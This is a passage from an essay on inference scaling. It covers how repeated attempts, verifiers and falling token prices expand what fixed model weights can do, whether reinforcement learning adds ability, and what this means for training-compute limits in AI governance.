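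The conversion is strictly valid only if the model stays the same. The other two rows assume that a cheaper replacement has the same coverage curve as the original. But two models with the same single-attempt score can have very different success rates on the hardest problems, which determine how much further attempts help. A small model trained to imitate a larger one could match its average score and still fail on more of the hardest problems. Developers would need to measure the new model's coverage before counting on the full gain.

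The benefit of extra attempts also depends heavily on the exponent, which Meir and colleagues estimated at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval but only 0.12 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite. With an exponent of 0.12, 13 times as many attempts reduce failures by only about a quarter.

### When people do the checking

Cheaper tokens also make language-model checks cheaper, but they don't reduce what a person charges to read a proof or review a code change. In the first example, suppose a person reviews every attempt the verifier accepts, catches all the mistakes and charges $10 per review. The model is right 20% of the time, so each solved problem takes an average of five attempts and 1.2 reviews. The computation costs $2.75 and the reviews cost $12. If computation becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls by only 17%, from $14.75 to $12.21.

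Cheaper attempts may also encourage people to try harder problems, which need more reviews. If the model is right 1% of the time and the verifier is unchanged, each solved problem takes about 100 attempts and six reviews. At the new price, the attempts and automatic checks cost about $4, while the reviews cost about $60. A further fall in token prices could save at most about $4, but reducing the verifier's false positive rate from 5% to 1% would cut the cost of reviews to about $20.

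## Whether fixing the weights fixes what a model can do

Suppose a developer stops training a model once it reaches a chosen level of ability, and assumes that its ability will stay there. An argument against that assumption has four premises:

1. The model gives some probability to correct solutions that it rarely produces.
2. An affordable number of attempts will include one of them.
3. Something can recognise it.
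4. Budgets grow, prices fall or methods improve after the weights are fixed.

If all four hold for a problem that is out of reach today, the same weights will solve it later.

The first premise is almost always true, even of bad models. Unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, a model gives some probability to every text that fits within its length limit, including every short proof and every piece of nonsense. The second premise is stricter because "affordable" sets a minimum for that probability.

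On hard problems, a model's success rate is often below that minimum. Gemma-2B, for example, failed most CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. But the argument holds if even some problems become solvable. Better methods, such as checking each step of a long task, can also raise a low success rate.

Recognising the right attempt is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. A verifier's false acceptances cap the success rate, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker for a business plan or a history essay. But a verifier can be written after the model is released, so someone could use next year's test suite with today's weights. In CodeMonkeys, a better method of selecting among the same edits solved more issues.

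The objection to the fourth premise is that the improvement may not come from the model itself. If a stronger model later writes hints or judges the attempts, it supplies part of the new ability. The price of an unchanged model also tends to fall slowly, though a single large cut, like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, can immediately make several times as many attempts affordable. But anyone worried about what a system can do has to consider the whole system, wherever its ability comes from.

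### Random typing and a proof checker

Suppose a program types random characters from a keyboard with 100 symbols, and Lean checks whether each text proves a given theorem. For any theorem that has a proof 200 characters long, the program will eventually type a proof with probability 1.

This could take up to 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, attempts on average. If every atom in the observable universe had made a trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10¹¹⁰.

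A random typist who knows no mathematics could prove a theorem given unlimited attempts, so we learn nothing about a person or model from the fact that they could do the same. Discussing their own use of coverage in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts.

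A language model needs far fewer attempts than the typist. A 200-character proof is about 57 tokens. If a model has a 90% chance of writing each token correctly, it produces the whole proof about once in 400 attempts.

### Expected cost per success

A more useful measure is the average cost per success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the harm from wrong submissions, so it calculates this measure as the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate. If that rate is zero, the cost per success is infinite. Even at a trillionth of a dollar per attempt, the random typist's proof could cost 10³⁸⁸ dollars.

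The measure also shows when a weak model is the better choice. Suppose a weak model costs 1 cent per attempt and a strong one costs $1:

| Problem | Weak model's success rate | Strong model's success rate | Weak model's cost per success | Strong model's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 99% | $0.0125 | $1.01 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 40% | $10 | $2.50 |
| Very hard | 0.0001% | 1% | $10,000 | $100 |

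Both models can in principle solve all three problems, but only the strong one solves the very hard problem at a price many people would pay.

Erol and colleagues found this pattern in real models. A correct two-digit addition cost $0.000048 with Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about 400 times as much. A correct answer on AIME 2024 cost $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1. They assumed that a human expert solves any problem for which the expert is cheaper, so most of the $15.33 is probably the expert's fee. They also found that majority voting and asking a model to refine its own answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

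For agents, a failed attempt can cost more than a successful one, because a stuck agent often continues until it runs out of budget. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) therefore separates the two:

$$\text{cost per success} = E_{\text{pass}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,E_{\text{fail}}$$

Here *E*_pass and *E*_fail are the average costs of a successful and a failed run. If *p* is 5% and a failed run costs three times as much as a successful one, getting one success costs on average 58 times as much as the successful run alone, because the total includes the failed runs.

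If the coverage exponent β is below 1 and the power law continues indefinitely, the average of 1/*p*, the expected number of samples needed to solve a problem, is infinite across a benchmark because the hardest problems dominate it. The share of problems for which 1/*p* is below a stated limit is a better summary.

The measure is also appropriate only if one success is enough. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents. But the ranking changed when each model's total cost was divided by the number of tasks it completed in all 20 trials. GPT-5.4 then came first at $6.80, GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third.

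### Does training add ability or make it cheaper?

If a model's rare successes reveal ability it already has, further training might mainly make them more frequent. Yue and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on problems where software can check the answer. They compared trained models with their base models, which are usually the versions that have had only pretraining. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition-style mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

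| Training | One attempt | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score but slightly reduced coverage. The pattern was similar for other models and for programming and visual problems. On AIME 2024, another trained version of the model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise coverage.

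One objection is that the base models were guessing. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and a language-model judge accepted its reasoning. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of the base version on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two other mathematics benchmarks and absent on a third.

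Guessing can't fully explain the base model's successes, because it doesn't produce working programs. Yue and colleagues also read the model's successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge. Its puzzles require the solver to build a factory that sorts robots, using a new programming language. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success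 rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The original success rate may not have been zero. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 12,800 failures would be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.02%. But an increase from 0.02% to nearly 100% would still reduce the average number of samples needed per success from about 5,000 to about one, and nobody sampling the original model 128 times per puzzle would have predicted it.

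*KARL* (2026) reports that training also added new abilities to an agent that searches documents. The trained agent's best result in two attempts was better than the original's best in 16. This evidence is weaker because the base model in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. The paper also counts a question as newly solved if the original agent failed it 16 times, but an agent with a 3% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

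### How often base models really overtake

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the apparent crossings could be due to chance. Separate error bars at each point can't show that two coverage curves cross, so Yang calculated a confidence band for the difference between the curves along their full length. Of nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one showed a significant crossing. That result was narrow, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing several models.

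The length limit also affected the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts and its trained version on 12%, which made the base model look worse than it was. Yang therefore repeated the comparison with a limit of about 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems. The table shows how far each trained model was ahead of its base model, in percentage points:

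| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Only the two smaller models showed a significant crossing. Yang also trained a small model in four ways with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. All four versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

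The losses came from a small group of problems. On 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model gave the same wrong answer in almost every attempt. Most other hard problems became easier. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of training, once solution strategies become specialised, any update that raises the average single-attempt success rate must lower the rate on at least one problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang's results suggest treating a single difference of that size with caution.

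Yue and colleagues therefore overstated how consistently base models overtake trained ones. But the most important finding here still holds. Much of what training made reliable was already possible without it, given more attempts. With 128 attempts, the two models in each of the four pairs in Yang's table scored within about 2 points of each other. Coverage with many attempts is therefore a useful warning of what further training could make routine, although the factory puzzles show that it can miss a large jump.

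### Getting more from a base model without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning from a base model by changing only how they sampled from it. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete text to the fourth power and rescales the results, which makes likely texts even more likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which acts on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Beginning A leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and beginning B leads to three with 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so A becomes more likely. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the beginnings, 40% and 60%, which gives A 0.16 and B 0.36. Power sampling therefore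 favours a beginning that leads to one very likely solution over one that leads to several less likely ones.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible texts, so the method approximates them. It writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns it. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block. The method uses no verifier, but it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

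| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The untrained model came close to the trained one on two benchmarks and beat it on HumanEval. But sampling at a low temperature alone, which needs no extra tokens, gave about three quarters of the gain on each benchmark.

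Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found smaller gains with three other base models. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but the trained models still scored about 10 points higher. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Accuracy reached 18.4% when the base model wrote the solutions but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which replaced only about 4% of the tokens. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

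The one-word opening is the better evidence about what a model with fixed weights can do, because it needs no other model at run time. However, the researchers learned which word to use from the trained model. The token replacements show that a few decisions matter a great deal, but those decisions had to come from the trained model.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to express such gains as equivalent amounts of training. Their 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covers tools, prompts, agent software, answer selection and new training data. They estimated that matching the improvement from most of these techniques would have taken more than 5 times as much training compute, and for some more than 20 times as much. Not all of these gains come from fixed weights,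 since some of the techniques include fine-tuning, typically at less than 1% of the original training cost.

In the same year, Villalobos and Atkinson studied the exchange directly in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut training compute by about a factor of 10 while using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* adds that the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few factors of 10.

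Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the 2023 rule on newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14, though either figure fits the rule.

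But how much inference compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla also compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

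The 2023 estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so part of what was once an add-on is now in the weights. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), this training also made models better at using extra inference compute. A 2023 estimate could therefore be too high or too low for a current model.

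### Limits on training and on weights

Many proposed limits on AI apply to training. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets thresholds for the total compute used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²².

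Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in the compute used to run models could derail this approach. Such growth would also make openly released weights less important and reduce the impact of the first human-level models, presumably because they would be expensive to run. A revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says only that it would "somewhat lower" the importance of open weights.

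*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about open weights. If extra inference helps open models catch up with closed ones, malicious users can switch to open models and avoid the closed models' safeguards. Both effects are possible, since open weights matter more to people who can afford to run them many times than to people who can't.

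There is a good case that limits on training would still work fairly well. Ruiloba Portilla found that gains from extra tokens levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training did better at every token budget. If the trade-off between training and inference compute stayed the same, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. But these data mostly concern tokens per answer, so they may understate what a model can achieve with many attempts and a proof checker.

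Money and chips also limit the gains. If an attempt costs 50 cents and one in 10,000 succeeds, each success costs $5,000 on average. That is cheap for an important proof or a way to break into a valuable computer system, both of which software can often check, but far too expensive for routine office work. If checking each attempt takes a month in a laboratory, 10,000 attempts are impractical even if the tokens are free.

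A pause at a chosen capability level therefore needs to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the checks, as well as the model. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A test with 100 attempts would miss the capability about 90% of the time, but someone who later made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A test with 1,000 failures and no successes is still consistent with a success rate of 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers should test with much larger budgets than they expect users to have, and repeat the tests when prices fall or better methods appear.

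A pause on training would also slow some of these changes. Epoch AI disagrees with Ord, arguing that high inference costs may not last because the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly. But much of that fall comes from new models, which a broad pause would prevent. Cheaper hardware, better agent software and new verifiers could still increase what the old weights can do. Training a verifier with a few hundred million parameters would probably use less compute than even MIRI's monitoring threshold.

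Ord also considers using inference to improve training. A developer can run a model with a lot of compute, keep its best solutions and train the next model on them. Keeping the weights fixed prevents this, but a limit on compute might not if the new training run is small enough. MIRI's proposal partly addresses this by separately limiting training after pretraining to 10²³ operations.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine, but are not enough without rules for how models are run. These rules are easier to apply to a company that runs a model for customers than to people who run open weights on their own chips. For open weights, regulators would probably have to rely on limiting access to large numbers of chips or on very thorough testing before release.
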